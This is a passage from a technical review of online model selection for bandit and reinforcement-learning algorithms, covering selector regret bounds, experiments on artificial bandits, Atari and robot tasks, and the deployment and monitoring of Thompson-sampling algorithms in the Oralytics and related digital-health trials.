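*Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) proves a similar result for choosing the number of features. A learner that knows which d features matter can achieve regret of order √(dT), but no algorithm can achieve this for every d without knowing d. Suppose an algorithm's regret over a million rounds is at most 10,000 whenever no more than 100 features matter. Then, ignoring constants, its regret must reach a million on some problem with 10,000 relevant features, whereas √(dT) would be 100,000. But the theorem includes a factor of 1/1,024,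 which reduces this lower bound to under 1,000. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but gives little indication of the actual regret in a run of this length.

A selector also isn't guaranteed to match the very low regret of its best base learner. In the paper on smoothing, Pacchiano and colleagues show that even if the best base learner's regret grows like ln T, a selector's regret can grow like √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1,000 instead of 14. Balancing with elimination can avoid this only under extra assumptions, for example that every misspecified learner's regret grows much faster than its candidate bound.

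### Limits of comparing learners with each other

The misspecification test can't use v*, so it can't detect when every learner in the pool is bad. If two learners both average 0.50 and the optimal policy earns 0.90, the test flags neither, except in rare statistical accidents. D³RB's estimates stay at 1, while the true regret coefficients reach 40 after 10,000 plays each. The regret bound still holds, because d* is at least 40, but it is so loose that the selector could earn nothing without violating it. A run without flags therefore shows only that no learner is clearly ahead of another. Adding a very different learner, such as plain UCB in a pool of linear algorithms, makes a shared error more likely to show up.

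In balancing with elimination, a flag means that a learner has exceeded the bound the user gave it, whereas in D³RB it means that the selector's current estimate of the learner's regret coefficient is too low. Since the estimate usually starts at 1, a sound learner with a coefficient of 5 may be flagged several times before the estimate is high enough. Even the best learner in the pool may be flagged if it explores while another has an early lead. Counting flags as evidence of faulty configurations would therefore be misleading. The share of rounds each learner receives late in the run is more informative, although it too depends on rewards from the whole run.

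Total regret grows with the size of the pool even when every learner is equally good. If M such learners each have regret d√n after n rounds and share T rounds equally, their total regret is d√(MT). With 16 learners, that is four times the regret of one learner playing every round, because each learns only from its own plays. Afshar and Pacchiano suggest letting learners use each other's episodes, but leave the theory of such sharing open. Each learner would weight an episode by how likely its own policy was to take the same actions, relative to the policy that played them. This weight is a product over the steps of the episode. If a policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 50 actions, the weight is about 9,100, so a few episodes could dominate the update.

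The selector has settings of its own. If the rewards range from 0 to 10 and the user keeps c = 1, the widths are ten times too narrow and the test can flag learners that were merely unlucky. The derivation also assumes that v* stays constant throughout the run.

### A Bayesian selector

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) avoids the misspecification test by using a prior over bandit problems. Its selector, B-MS, first lets every learner act once. In each later round, it draws an average reward for each arm from the posterior. It then calculates how much each learner's past actions would have lost if those averages were correct, and picks the learner with the smallest loss. Suppose the draw gives arm A an average of 0.9 and arm B 0.4. A learner that has played A 90 times and B 10 times has lost 5, and one that has played each arm 5 times has lost 2.5, so the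 second learner acts. Every reward updates the same posterior, whichever learner earned it.

If each base learner always plays one fixed arm, B-MS is the same as Thompson sampling after the first few rounds. Unlike Thompson sampling alone, B-MS can also use base learners with cleverer strategies, such as deliberately playing a bad arm because its reward reveals which arm is best.

Afshar and colleagues give a bound on Bayesian regret of order

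d*M√T + √(MT),

again up to logarithms. Here d* is the best learner's regret coefficient on the problem where that coefficient is highest. For five learners, d* = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is about 52,000, compared with 274,000 for D³RB. This doesn't contradict Marinov and Zimmert's lower bound, which concerns the worst problem and not an average over the prior. The theorem also assumes that the selector's prior is correct.

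One lemma in the proof seems too strong as stated. It bounds the regret of the learner with the least regret so far by d*√n, where n is the number of times that learner has played. But a bad learner may have lost little only because it has rarely played. A good learner with a coefficient of 10 may lose up to 10√10,000 = 1,000 in 10,000 plays. A bad learner that loses 1 in every round has lost the same amount after only 1,000 plays, when the lemma would limit its regret to 10√1,000, or about 316. The bound being proved may still hold once the lemma is repaired, since the learner with the least regret has by definition lost no more than the good one.

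With a correct prior, B-MS has an advantage when all the base learners are bad. It estimates the best arm's reward from the posterior, so its estimates of the learners' losses can keep rising even when the learners' average rewards are equal, though it must still let one of them act. With a wrong prior, B-MS loses this advantage, and in simulations it recovered only if at least one base learner had the right prior.

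## Judging the experiments on switching between configurations

With five learners, the bound for D³RB becomes informative only after about 4.5 million rounds, so anyone deciding whether to use a selector in a shorter run has to rely on experiments. The most extensive experiments use artificial bandits, where the experimenter knows the optimal value and can calculate the regret exactly.

### Seven selectors on artificial bandits

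In their 2023 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues compared seven selectors on six benchmarks, with 100 runs of each. Two benchmarks have five arms with normally distributed noise and use UCB learners. The other four are linear bandits, with or without contexts, and use learners based on a linear version of Thompson sampling. The learners in a pool are either copies of one algorithm or differ in exploration strength or number of features.

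Besides D³RB, ED²RB and Corral, the selectors were UCB, EXP3, a greedy rule that always picks the learner with the highest average reward so far, and balancing with elimination. The last of these, "Grid" in the table, had several copies of each learner with different candidate bounds. The average regrets were:

| Pool | D³RB | ED²RB | Corral | Grid | UCB | Greedy | EXP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
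| Copies, five arms | 431 | 560 | 5,498 | 6,452 | 574 | 6,404 | 5,892 |
| Exploration, five arms | 1,608 | 1,413 | 2,807 | 3,452 | 918 | 2,505 | 3,007 |
| Exploration, linear | 1,150 | 1,135 | 2,605 | 3,169 | 3,052 | 2,553 | 2,491 |
| Exploration, contexts | 411 | 406 | 1,632 | 1,073 | 1,644 | 991 | 1,086 |
| Features, linear | 1,733 | 1,556 | 3,166 | 4,223 | 3,932 | 3,385 | 3,315 |
| Features, contexts | 2,347 | 2,365 | 5,294 | 6,258 | 5,718 | 4,778 | 5,742 |

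D³RB or ED²RB had the lowest average regret on five of the six benchmarks, usually by a wide margin. Plain UCB had the lowest on the other, a five-armed bandit with different exploration strengths, averaging 918 against 1,413 for ED²RB, although no theorem covers UCB as a selector.

On the copies, D³RB's regret was 431 ± 182 (two standard errors), compared with 574 ± 34 for UCB, 5,498 ± 340 for Corral and 6,452 ± 230 for the grid. The difference between D³RB and UCB could be due to chance. With 100 runs, the margins imply a standard deviation between runs of about 910 for D³RB and 170 for UCB. Since regret can't be negative, at least one of D³RB's runs must have had regret above 2,300. Someone who has only one run might therefore prefer UCB on this benchmark.

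That preference wouldn't carry over to a version with yes-or-no rewards, one of 12 further tests in the appendix. UCB did worst of the seven selectors there, with 17,174 ± 1,737. D³RB had 6,694 ± 3,738, which is too uncertain to separate it from Corral's 8,972 ± 818. Across all 18 tests, D³RB or ED²RB had the lowest average in 15, UCB in two, and the greedy rule in one, where all seven selectors were within 5% of each other.

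The comparison with Corral depends partly on Corral's learning rate. When Pacchiano and colleagues made it ten times larger, Corral's regret on the copies fell from 5,498 to 2,598, still far above D³RB's. On a five-armed bandit with yes-or-no rewards and different exploration strengths, Corral's regret fell from 2,439 to 319, well below D³RB's 811. But the larger learning rate made Corral worse on several other benchmarks, and a user wouldn't know in advance which rate to choose. Pacchiano and colleagues used c = 1 and d_min = 1 for D³RB and ED²RB throughout. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the paper's concentration bound requires a c nearly twice as large, so the good results on the five-armed bandits came from a setting that the theorem doesn't cover.

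### How a selector can beat every learner in its pool

In one of Pacchiano and colleagues' examples, ED²RB had a lower expected regret than either of its two base learners. Both learners were UCB with confidence widths that were too narrow, roughly corresponding to assumed noise standard deviations of 2.1 and 2.8 when the true value was 6. How well such a learner does depends on luck, and a selector with two of them can do well if either has a good run.

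The crude learner from the two-armed example shows the size of the effect. Over 10,000 rounds, one copy has an expected regret of about 1,809, because it settles on the inferior arm B in 36% of runs. Suppose D³RB chooses between two independent copies, with c = 2 to suit the noise. In 41% of runs both copies settle on the better arm, A, and the regret is negligible. In 46% they settle on different arms. The test then flags the bad copy after about 430 plays of each, and the bad copy hardly acts again, so the regret is about 216. In the remaining 13% both copies are stuck on B and the regret is 5,000. The average is about 750, less than half that of a single copy. (This takes the observed averages to be close to their true values.)

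The gain comes from the differences between runs. Copies that all learned at the same steady pace would only divide the data among them.

### How many copies to run

Reinforcement learning with neural networks also gives very different results with different seeds, so running several copies of one configuration is an obvious use of a selector. Afshar and Pacchiano give the number of copies as ln δ/ln γ, rounded up, where γ is the failure rate of a single copy and δ is the tolerated risk that every copy fails. With γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives four copies, and the probability that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

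The formula assumes that failures are independent. This is reasonable for a fixed problem if each copy has its own seed and learns only from its own episodes, but γ then has to be the failure rate on that problem. Suppose a configuration always fails on 20% of problems because its network is too small, and fails in 12.5% of runs on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 30%, so the formula again gives four copies. But changing the seed doesn't make the network larger, so all four copies will still fail on at least 20% of problems.

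When four copies are equally good, each also gets only about a quarter of the episodes. If a learner usually needs a million steps to solve a task, four copies sharing a million steps may all run out before solving it, even though none has exceeded its regret bound, which is how the theorem defines failure. A failure rate measured on full-length runs doesn't include this risk.

More copies can therefore increase expected regret. In the two-armed example, the same calculation gives an expected regret of about 420 with four copies but 990 with ten, because each bad copy loses around 250 before the test detects it, and ten copies include more bad ones. Afshar and Pacchiano's discussion of copies contains no experiment, so the evidence for this use of selectors comes from the artificial bandits.

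### Tests of Bayesian selection

The Bayesian selector B-MS has so far been tested only on bandits. Afshar and colleagues had it choose among six UCB learners whose confidence widths differed by a factor of up to 1,000, on five-armed problems drawn from a known prior. Over 1,000 rounds, its average regret was close to that of the best width. In a linear bandit with ten features, it also came close to the best of five learners.

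These tests compare B-MS with its own base learners, not with D³RB or Corral. They also give B-MS the correct prior, which the UCB learners don't use. Someone with that prior could run Thompson sampling directly. In a separate test with one fixed arm per learner, the regret of B-MS almost exactly matched that of Thompson sampling, as the theory predicts.

A problem with eight ordinary arms and three informative ones gives a better reason to use B-MS. One ordinary arm gives 1 on average and the other seven give ½. The informative arms give 0 or −1, and together their rewards encode the number of the best arm in binary. Thompson sampling never plays them, because none of them is the best arm in any problem the prior allows. A specialised learner plays them first to identify the best arm. With both kinds of learner in its pool, B-MS had lower regret than Thompson sampling alone.

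Afshar and colleagues also tested wrong priors, using two arms and Thompson sampling learners. The true prior gave the arms average rewards of 0 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The selector's wrong prior put the second average at −0.1, four standard deviations too low. B-MS recovered from this over 5,000 rounds when one learner had the correct prior. The prior was not very hard to overcome in a run of that length. With a noise level of 1, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives the prior the weight of 400 observations per arm. (The paper's figure of 2,500 would match a standard deviation of 0.02.)

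When every learner could update on every reward, B-MS did better in all four combinations of right and wrong priors. Sharing rewards is simple in these bandits because an arm's reward has the same distribution whichever learner chose it. The result doesn't show that sharing would work for PPO, whose updates rely on episodes played by its own current policy.

### Tests with neural networks

In their 2025 paper, Afshar and Pacchiano used D³RB to choose between three network architectures for DQN on four Atari games. Architecture 2 did best when each ran alone. Architecture 1 had about as many parameters but only one convolutional layer, and architecture 3 had as many layers as architecture 2 but fewer parameters. D³RB divided the rounds as follows:

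| Game | Architecture 1 | Architecture 2 | Architecture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| MsPacman | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Architecture 2 received the largest share of rounds in every game, but in MsPacman its lead over architecture 1 was a single percentage point. The other two architectures together received between 42% and 59% of rounds. Even so, D³RB reached rewards comparable to architecture 2 running alone. This could happen if architecture 2 stops improving well before the end of a full run, so that about half the data is enough. In a shorter run or a harder game, having less data could matter more.

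The second experiment compared six selectors on three simulated robots. Each selector chose among five PPO learners, with step sizes of 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. UCB led at first and then stalled, because it kept choosing the step size that had looked best early on. D³RB and ED²RB ended with the highest rewards. *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2024) had reported the same pattern with ten step sizes on a simulated humanoid.

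Laroche and Feraud propose another solution to UCB's problem in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Selection*. Their selector divides the run into epochs, freezes the learners' policies within each epoch and restarts a bandit algorithm at the start of the next. Freezing the policies keeps each learner's average reward fixed within an epoch, as the bandit algorithm assumes. Neither PPO experiment included this selector.

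Choosing step sizes this way differs from the usual practice of lowering the step size during training, which keeps the same network and everything it has learned so far. Each PPO learner has its own network, so when D³RB moves from a step size of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, it also moves to a network that has learned only from the 10⁻⁴ learner's episodes.

All these neural-network results are averages over three seeds, too few to show how often a selector fails or whether a difference of one percentage point is more than chance. The pools had only three to ten learners. The tasks are standard benchmarks, for which researchers already know settings that work, so it was easy to include a good one. On an unfamiliar problem every learner in the pool might be poor, which D³RB can't detect. The best evidence is the failure of UCB, since it appeared in both PPO experiments and has a clear explanation. Afshar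 and Pacchiano also present D³RB as suited to changing conditions, but only the learners changed in these tests, so we don't know how it performs when the environment changes during a run.

### Does the compute share follow a formula?

Afshar and Pacchiano state, as a theorem about D³RB, that a learner's share of the rounds is exactly proportional to 1/d², where d is its true regret coefficient. A learner's regret after n plays is d√n, unless it is so low that the fixed minimum applies, so this implies that every learner has lost exactly the same total reward.

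The example with two learners that average 0.50 and 0.60 contradicts the formula. Suppose learner 2 is optimal and d_min = 1. At the first flag, each learner has been played about 3,400 times. Learner 1 has lost 340, so its regret coefficient is 340/√3,400, or 5.8, while learner 2's is 1. Learner 1's share should be 3% under the formula, but it has been played in 50% of the rounds. After about 57,000 rounds, its share is still 6%, twice the formula's value.

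The printed proof begins correctly, by squaring the factor of three within which D³RB keeps the potentials. This gives

nᵢ ≤ 9 · (d̂ⱼ/d̂ᵢ)² · nⱼ,

where d̂ is the estimated coefficient. The next step replaces the estimates with the true coefficients. It relies on a lemma that an estimate is at most about twice the true value, but d̂ᵢ is in the denominator, so the step would need a lower limit on the estimate. The proof has none, and at the first flag learner 1's estimate is only 1 when its true coefficient is 5.8. The last step drops the factor of 9 and treats the inequality as an equality.

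The proof therefore supports the formula only for estimated coefficients, and the ratio it gives between two learners' rounds is proven only to within a factor of 9. If one learner's estimate is half another's, the formula gives it four times as many rounds, but under the inequality the ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 36.

For the true coefficients, the lemmas in the 2023 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues give a much weaker guarantee. No learner can have more than 36(dⱼ/d_min)² times as many rounds as learner j, where dⱼ is now the highest coefficient that learner j has reached. In a pool of three, this bound guarantees only 1 round in 73, even to a learner with dⱼ = d_min. The shares of 41% to 58% on Atari are far higher, so the evidence for a tendency to favour good learners comes mainly from experiments.

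The 2024 paper by Afshar and Pacchiano makes a related claim, that D³RB selects a learner with a constant loss per round at most √N times in N episodes. This can only describe the order of growth, because in the example with 57,000 rounds, learner 1 was played about 3,400 times, while √N is about 240.

### Selectors and sweeps with the same number of interactions

A sweep over the three DQN architectures can use the same total number of episodes as one run of D³RB, although running each architecture at full length would take three times as many. If the sweep divides the episodes equally, each architecture gets 33%, compared with the 41% to 58% that D³RB gave the best one. A sweep could also give each architecture 10% and the remaining 70% to the one that did best, which would end up with 80%. That beats D³RB if the ranking after the short trials is correct. UCB's failure with PPO shows that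 an early ranking can be wrong, so the choice between a sweep and a selector depends on how soon good configurations pull ahead.

In 2024, Afshar and Pacchiano came close to testing whether D³RB, which switches between step sizes, ends with a better policy than the best learner trained with a single step size. They trained ten separate PPO learners, each with a different step size and about a tenth of the episodes that the selectors used. D³RB had given more episodes to the step sizes that reached higher rewards in these separate runs. But the comparison shows only each separate learner's highest reward and D³RB's selection counts, so it doesn't establish whether D³RB's final policy was better.

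In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) compared methods for a related problem, giving each the same total number of interactions. They first trained 16 policies on a fixed dataset, using four algorithms with four settings each. Each method then had a million interactions with a simulator to fine-tune the policies. Only the best policy found counted, so rewards lost along the way did not matter, unlike in a regret bound.

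In each step of 5,000 interactions, the selector uses 4,000 to train one policy and 1,000 to evaluate it. It fits a straight line to the policy's last few scores and extrapolates the line to forecast its performance. It then picks the policy whose forecast is the fewest standard errors below the best score so far. The selector can therefore choose a policy that is still improving over one that is currently better but has stopped learning.

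On a scale where 0 is a policy of random actions and 100 is the best result that any of the 16 could have reached with the whole budget, the averages over nine simulated tasks were:

| Method | 750,000 interactions | 1,000,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | 76.6 | 82.3 |
| One policy chosen at random | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Equal split over all 16 | 60.8 | 63.1 |

The selector's advantage was largest on a one-legged robot, where it scored 87 with the full budget, compared with 53 for a random choice and 34 for an equal split. An equal split gives each policy only about 62,500 interactions, too few for the walking robots, which improve only after long training. On two easier tasks, an equal split already scored 99 or more, leaving almost no room for the selector to improve on it. The selector had the most trouble where no policy improved for a long time, because it kept trying one after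 another. With the smaller budget, it did clearly worse than a random choice on three of the 23 datasets.

Bozkurt and colleagues used four seeds per dataset. Their results also depend on how many recent scores the selector uses for its forecast. The paper lists this number as three for the main results, but in its sensitivity test, changing the number to three lowers the results by 5.6 points on average. The main results therefore probably used four, the best of the five values tested. Even after subtracting 5.6 points, the selector is about 12 points ahead of a random choice with the full budget.

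The experiment omits the most obvious alternative, which is to evaluate all 16 policies briefly and spend the rest of the budget fine-tuning the best one. At 1,000 interactions per evaluation, choosing the policy would use 1.6% of the budget. The paper reports that the best policy scored 28.6 on average before fine-tuning, but not what it would have scored after fine-tuning with the remaining 984,000 interactions.

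## Running a learning algorithm in the field

A team running a learning algorithm in the field can't calculate regret or redo a badly configured run, and it often has to keep the same settings throughout. Oralytics, a phone app that prompts people to brush their teeth well, is unusually well documented, because its developers published the settings, a log of faults and an analysis of whether the algorithm learned.

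*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first full trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 patients from Los Angeles dental clinics for 70 days each and gave them toothbrushes with sensors. Twice a day, an hour before the participant's usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, so each person contributed 140 decision times.

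### The reward and the learner

Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, up to a maximum of 180. The reward is this number minus a cost, which applies when the algorithm sends a prompt to someone who has recently had many. The learner predicts the reward from five features f: the time of day, brushing quality over the past week, the number of prompts over the past week, whether the participant opened the app the day before, and a constant. Its model is

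expected reward = f·α₀ + π f·α₁ + (a − π) f·β,

where a is 1 if the algorithm sends a prompt and 0 otherwise, π is the probability of sending one, and α₀, α₁ and β are weights that the algorithm learns. Sending a prompt instead of staying silent changes the expected reward by f·β, called the advantage.

Subtracting π from a keeps errors in the first two terms, the baseline, from biasing the estimate of β, though they still add noise. This works because the algorithm draws a at random with the known probability π, so a − π averages zero whatever the participant's situation. An error in the form of the advantage can still bias the estimate.

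Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt with probability equal to the posterior probability that the advantage is positive. The generalised version in Oralytics passes the advantage through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and averages the result over the posterior. Each action therefore has at least a 20% chance of being chosen, which gives analysts data on both. The smooth curve also makes a repeat of the trial more likely to produce similar probabilities.

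Under these limits, if a prompt adds 10 seconds in some situation, the algorithm still withholds it at least 20% of the time. It therefore loses at least 2 seconds per decision in that situation on average, however long it runs. A regret bound that grows like √T cannot hold in the long run against the best unrestricted policy, though one might hold against the best policy within the same limits.

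The prior puts the average advantage at zero, unless the participant opened the app the day before, when it is 53 seconds. That is large compared with the trial's average brushing quality of about 69, but this part of the prior is weak. Its standard deviation is 56 and the model's noise variance is 3,878, so if prompts go out half the time, it carries as much weight as data from about five decision times (3,878/(56² × ¼)). The prior on the difference between morning and evening prompts is much tighter, with a standard deviation of 12, and carries as much weight as data from 108 evenings. That is more than the 70 evenings one participant supplies, but 24 participants together supply 168 in a week.

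### Which settings the team fixed in advance

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, require researchers to register a trial's design beforehand. Ad hoc changes to the algorithm would also have made the results hard to replicate. The team therefore had to settle the whole design using earlier data, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Two studies, ROBAS 2 and ROBAS 3, had recorded the brushing of 32 and 31 people who received no prompts, and a pilot had sent prompts to nine people for 35 days.

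The team used the pilot to set the prior and the noise variance, in consultation with health scientists. These stayed fixed, as did the features, the reward model and the limits of 0.2 and 0.8. The team then used a simulator built from ROBAS 3 to choose how many participants should share a model, the steepness of the S-shaped curve and the size of the cost. Nobody in ROBAS 3 had received a prompt, so the team had to guess the effects of prompts in this simulator.

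The prior and the simulator at least came from different people. By contrast, *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a forthcoming trial that takes both from one earlier study of cardiac patients. That study randomised its activity suggestions, so it has real data on their effects. But a simulator built from the same data as the prior will tend to agree with it, so it is a weak test of whether the prior suits new participants.

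### Where the model was only approximate

A prompt today may affect how someone responds to a prompt tomorrow, so an MDP would describe the problem better than a bandit. In their design document, Trella and colleagues accept this but argue that 140 noisy decision times per person are too few to learn how states change. A bandit algorithm introduces bias but avoids the errors of a badly estimated transition model.

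The cost term partly makes up for that bias. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, call it a "crude proxy" for delayed effects. An early version took 100 seconds off the reward if the participant had recently received prompts at more than about 80% of decision times, and another 100 if the participant brushed well and had recently received prompts at more than about half of them. In simulations, the version without a cost term always did worst. However, the simulated participants lost interest in prompts under exactly the conditions that triggered the cost term, so the result shows that the term helps if the team's guess about annoyance is right.

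Full pooling, in which all participants share one model, is another approximation, since people differ. It is attractive because each person's data are noisy. With a standard deviation of 62 seconds and prompts at half of the decision times, the average effect of a prompt estimated from one person's complete data has a standard error of about 10.5 seconds. Pooling data from 72 people reduces the standard error to 1.2 seconds.

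The model also assumes normal noise with the same variance everywhere, although brushing quality was zero at 48% of decision times. If someone brushes for 130 seconds in half of their sessions and skips the rest, the variance of their brushing times is 4,225. If they skip only one session in twenty, it is about 800, so a single noise variance can't fit both cases.

On average, the setting was about right. The variance of a participant's brushing quality averaged 3,883 in the trial, compared with the assumed 3,878, but the close match is partly luck. The features explain some of the variation within participants, which lowers the noise, while pooling adds stable differences between participants, which raises it. From the published share of zeros and the mean and variance of the other values, these differences come to a variance of about 1,360. (The trial paper lists 69, which appears to be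 the average brushing quality.)

### Algorithm fidelity

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term algorithm fidelity for two responsibilities of a learning algorithm, safeguarding participants and preserving the scientific usefulness of the data. The term covers only problems that the algorithm causes or directly controls, which excludes a crash of the phone app. The definition doesn't require low regret, and an algorithm could satisfy it without learning anything.

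The planning phase starts with fallbacks. Every morning, Oralytics produced a 70-day schedule of prompts. The first day used current data, the next two weeks used the latest available data plus guesses, and the remaining days used a probability of 0.5. If a phone couldn't get a new schedule, it followed the last one. If the algorithm couldn't build a schedule from its policy, it used 0.5 throughout. If data arrived damaged or not at all, the algorithm saved whatever data it had but didn't use it in updates.

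The team also set limits on the number of prompts and the action probabilities, and decided which data it had to save. These included the random seeds, the code versions and the raw measurements behind each reward.

During the trial, the team sorted problems by urgency. Red problems threatened participants or the data, for example if someone received a prompt at every decision time for a week. Yellow problems only stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising. Both triggered automatic emails, at least in the plan, although staff checked for some red problems by hand. Green problems needed only a written record so that analysts could allow for them. The main faults were:

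| Fault | Participants affected | How the team noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning service went down | 23 for two days, later 24 for two days | Automatic check | Phones followed their last schedules; the team restarted the service |
| Algorithm couldn't read its database | 1, 1 and 5, on three separate days | Automatic check | Prompts went out with probability 0.5; the team restarted the database |
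| App data missing or damaged | 1 for six days, another for two | Automatic check | Updates left out the data; the team fixed the requests and the data format |
| Some phones received blank schedules | Number not published | Staff saw few scheduled prompts on a dashboard | Engineers fixed the central controller, which hadn't waited long enough for the schedules |

The first three kinds of fault affected about 109 of 5,530 participant-days, or 2%. Another engineering error, which isn't in the fault log, did far more damage. It saved seven participants' data incorrectly, so the analysts had to leave out those seven, who made up 9% of the people enrolled.

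Fallbacks also complicate later updates. If a phone follows an old schedule, the old policy set the probability of a prompt, so using the new policy's probability as π would undermine the protection that a − π gives. Oralytics therefore stored the schedule, policy and probability used for each action.

### Judging performance without the optimal policy

Every participant used the algorithm, so the trial had no comparison group, and the algorithm's regret is unknown. Trella and colleagues instead built a new simulator from the data of the 72 participants with usable data. It has a separate model for each person, which first simulates whether the person brushes and then how well.

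Trella and colleagues reran the trial 500 times with full pooling and 500 times with a separate learner for each participant. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. The difference is about five standard errors but only a third of a second. For the quarter of participants who brushed worst, there was no clear difference. They conclude that pooling was worth it, though the results support the weaker claim that pooling did no harm and may have helped slightly.

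The re-sampling analysis asks whether the algorithm learned when prompts help. In the trial, its estimate of the advantage rose steadily in some situations, but random choices and noisy rewards can produce such a trend by chance. For each situation, the analysis has five steps:

1. Take the fitted models of all 72 participants.
2. Change them so that a prompt has no average effect in the chosen situation, while keeping its effects elsewhere as close as possible to the fitted ones.
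3. Rerun the whole trial 500 times with the real start dates and weekly updates.
4. After each update, divide the algorithm's estimated advantage by its posterior standard deviation.
5. Compare the values from the real trial with those from the 500 reruns. If the real values drift away from the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Trella and colleagues did this for 16 situations. On evenings when participants had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, the algorithm learned that a prompt helped, and the reruns rarely produced such a trend. On mornings when participants had brushed well, received more prompts and opened the app, it learned that a prompt was ineffective. The data had moved its estimate away from the prior, which put the advantage of a prompt at 53 seconds. In a third situation, on mornings after poor brushing, the estimate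 also climbed during the trial, but it climbed in much the same way in the reruns.

The analysis supports the choice of features, since they helped the algorithm to tell these situations apart, but it supports some individual findings less well than others. With 16 comparisons, one or so may stand out by chance, and the situations aren't independent because they share the same five weights. The simulator also replaces any negative effect of a prompt with zero, so an effect that varies around zero from day to day becomes slightly positive on average in the reruns. This makes the finding that prompts were ineffective on some mornings less certain.

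Even a perfect simulator would leave open the main question, which is how much more the algorithm earns than random prompts would. It can learn the sign of an advantage and still earn little more, because the advantage is small or because its probabilities must stay between 0.2 and 0.8. Off-policy evaluation, which Trella and colleagues list among possible later analyses, could address this question. It reweights the logged decisions by how likely another policy would have been to make them. For a policy that always uses a probability of 0.5, no weight exceeds 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so a few decisions can't dominate the estimate. But if the analysis reweights single decisions, it measures only immediate rewards and misses any annoyance the prompts cause later.

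### What two other trials monitored

MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis, ran a similar algorithm with 122 participants in spring 2024. The reward was a score from 0 to 3 for engagement with the app. The model partially pooled data across participants by combining shared weights with individual deviations. The algorithm also re-estimated the noise variance every week, so a bad initial value would have done less lasting harm than in Oralytics.

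*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Oralytics team had little time to build its monitoring and used broad checks, so engineers had to trace the cause of each problem by hand. The MiWaves team learned from this and wrote more detailed checks, but still didn't foresee its most serious problems. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but did not pass the change to the algorithm, which then gave some people the decisions meant for others. Later the server ran out of memory twice, and the team added a check for that.

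An earlier version of the monitoring paper, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues' *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), lists all the checks. One was meant to raise an alarm if a participant received prompts at more than 80% of the decision times in a week, and another if the participant received them at less than 20%. If the algorithm sends prompts with probability 0.5, about 1.3% of weeks meet one of these conditions by chance, and the share is higher for other probabilities. With 122 participants and four weeks each, chance alone should produce at least six alarms, yet Trella and colleagues report that no such problem came up. They may have counted only alarms with a real cause. Still, when a check raises no alarms where chance should produce some, it is worth testing the check with made-up data.

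A third trial, LowSalt4Life 2, is meant to reduce salt intake in people with high blood pressure. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's Thompson sampling algorithm, which decides whether to send a notification when a participant arrives at a shop or restaurant. The reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes.

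| | Oralytics | MiWaves | LowSalt4Life 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision times per person | 140 in 70 days | 60 in 30 days | 2 to 4 a week |
| Updates | Weekly | Daily | After 2 and 4 months |
| Noise variance | Fixed | Re-estimated weekly | None needed for a yes-or-no reward |

Gonzalez and colleagues count their model as "breaking" if the regression fails to run or its simulated draws from the posterior are unreliable. This tests the computation, so a model can pass and still predict badly. They also identify an assumption that is likely to fail late in the trial, namely that opening the app indicates good behaviour. A participant who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need to open it. The algorithm may then send too few reminders, which the team accepted because people also tire of notifications.

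### What to log

The published checks in Oralytics and MiWaves cover software, data and the number of prompts, but none compares rewards with the model's predictions. Oralytics stored the features, actions, probabilities, rewards and every version of the posterior, which is all the data this comparison needs. A team can calculate the residual for each reward by subtracting the prediction made before the reward arrived. The figures below assume 24 participants, who have 336 decision times a week in total, and noise with a standard deviation of 62 seconds.

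- The variance of the residuals tests the noise setting. With normal noise, a weekly estimate has a standard error of about 8%, so a variance 25% above the setting deserves attention. Separate figures for each action and context can reveal noise that an overall average hides.
- The correlation between a participant's successive residuals (autocorrelation) tests whether the noise is independent. A value above about 0.11 in a week would be unusual under independence. In a pooled model, stable differences between people also produce such a correlation, so the team should check whether it persists after subtracting each person's average.
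- The average residual in each context, with and without a prompt, tests the form of the reward model. For a group of 100 decision times, the standard error is about 6 seconds, so an average of 20 points to a real error. Averages by participant test pooling, and averages by week test whether people's responses stay the same over time.
- The action probabilities, together with the actions that participants actually received, test the randomisation. The weekly number of prompts should usually be within 18 of the sum of the probabilities. If many probabilities are close to 0.2 or 0.8 before much data has arrived, the prior may be too confident.
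- The residual that follows a prompt, compared with the residual that follows no prompt, tests the bandit assumption that actions have no later effects. The comparison should use decisions with similar features and probabilities.
- Occasional measurements of the real goal, such as salt intake, test whether the reward still stands for it. The team needs them throughout the trial, because the link can weaken as participants change their habits.
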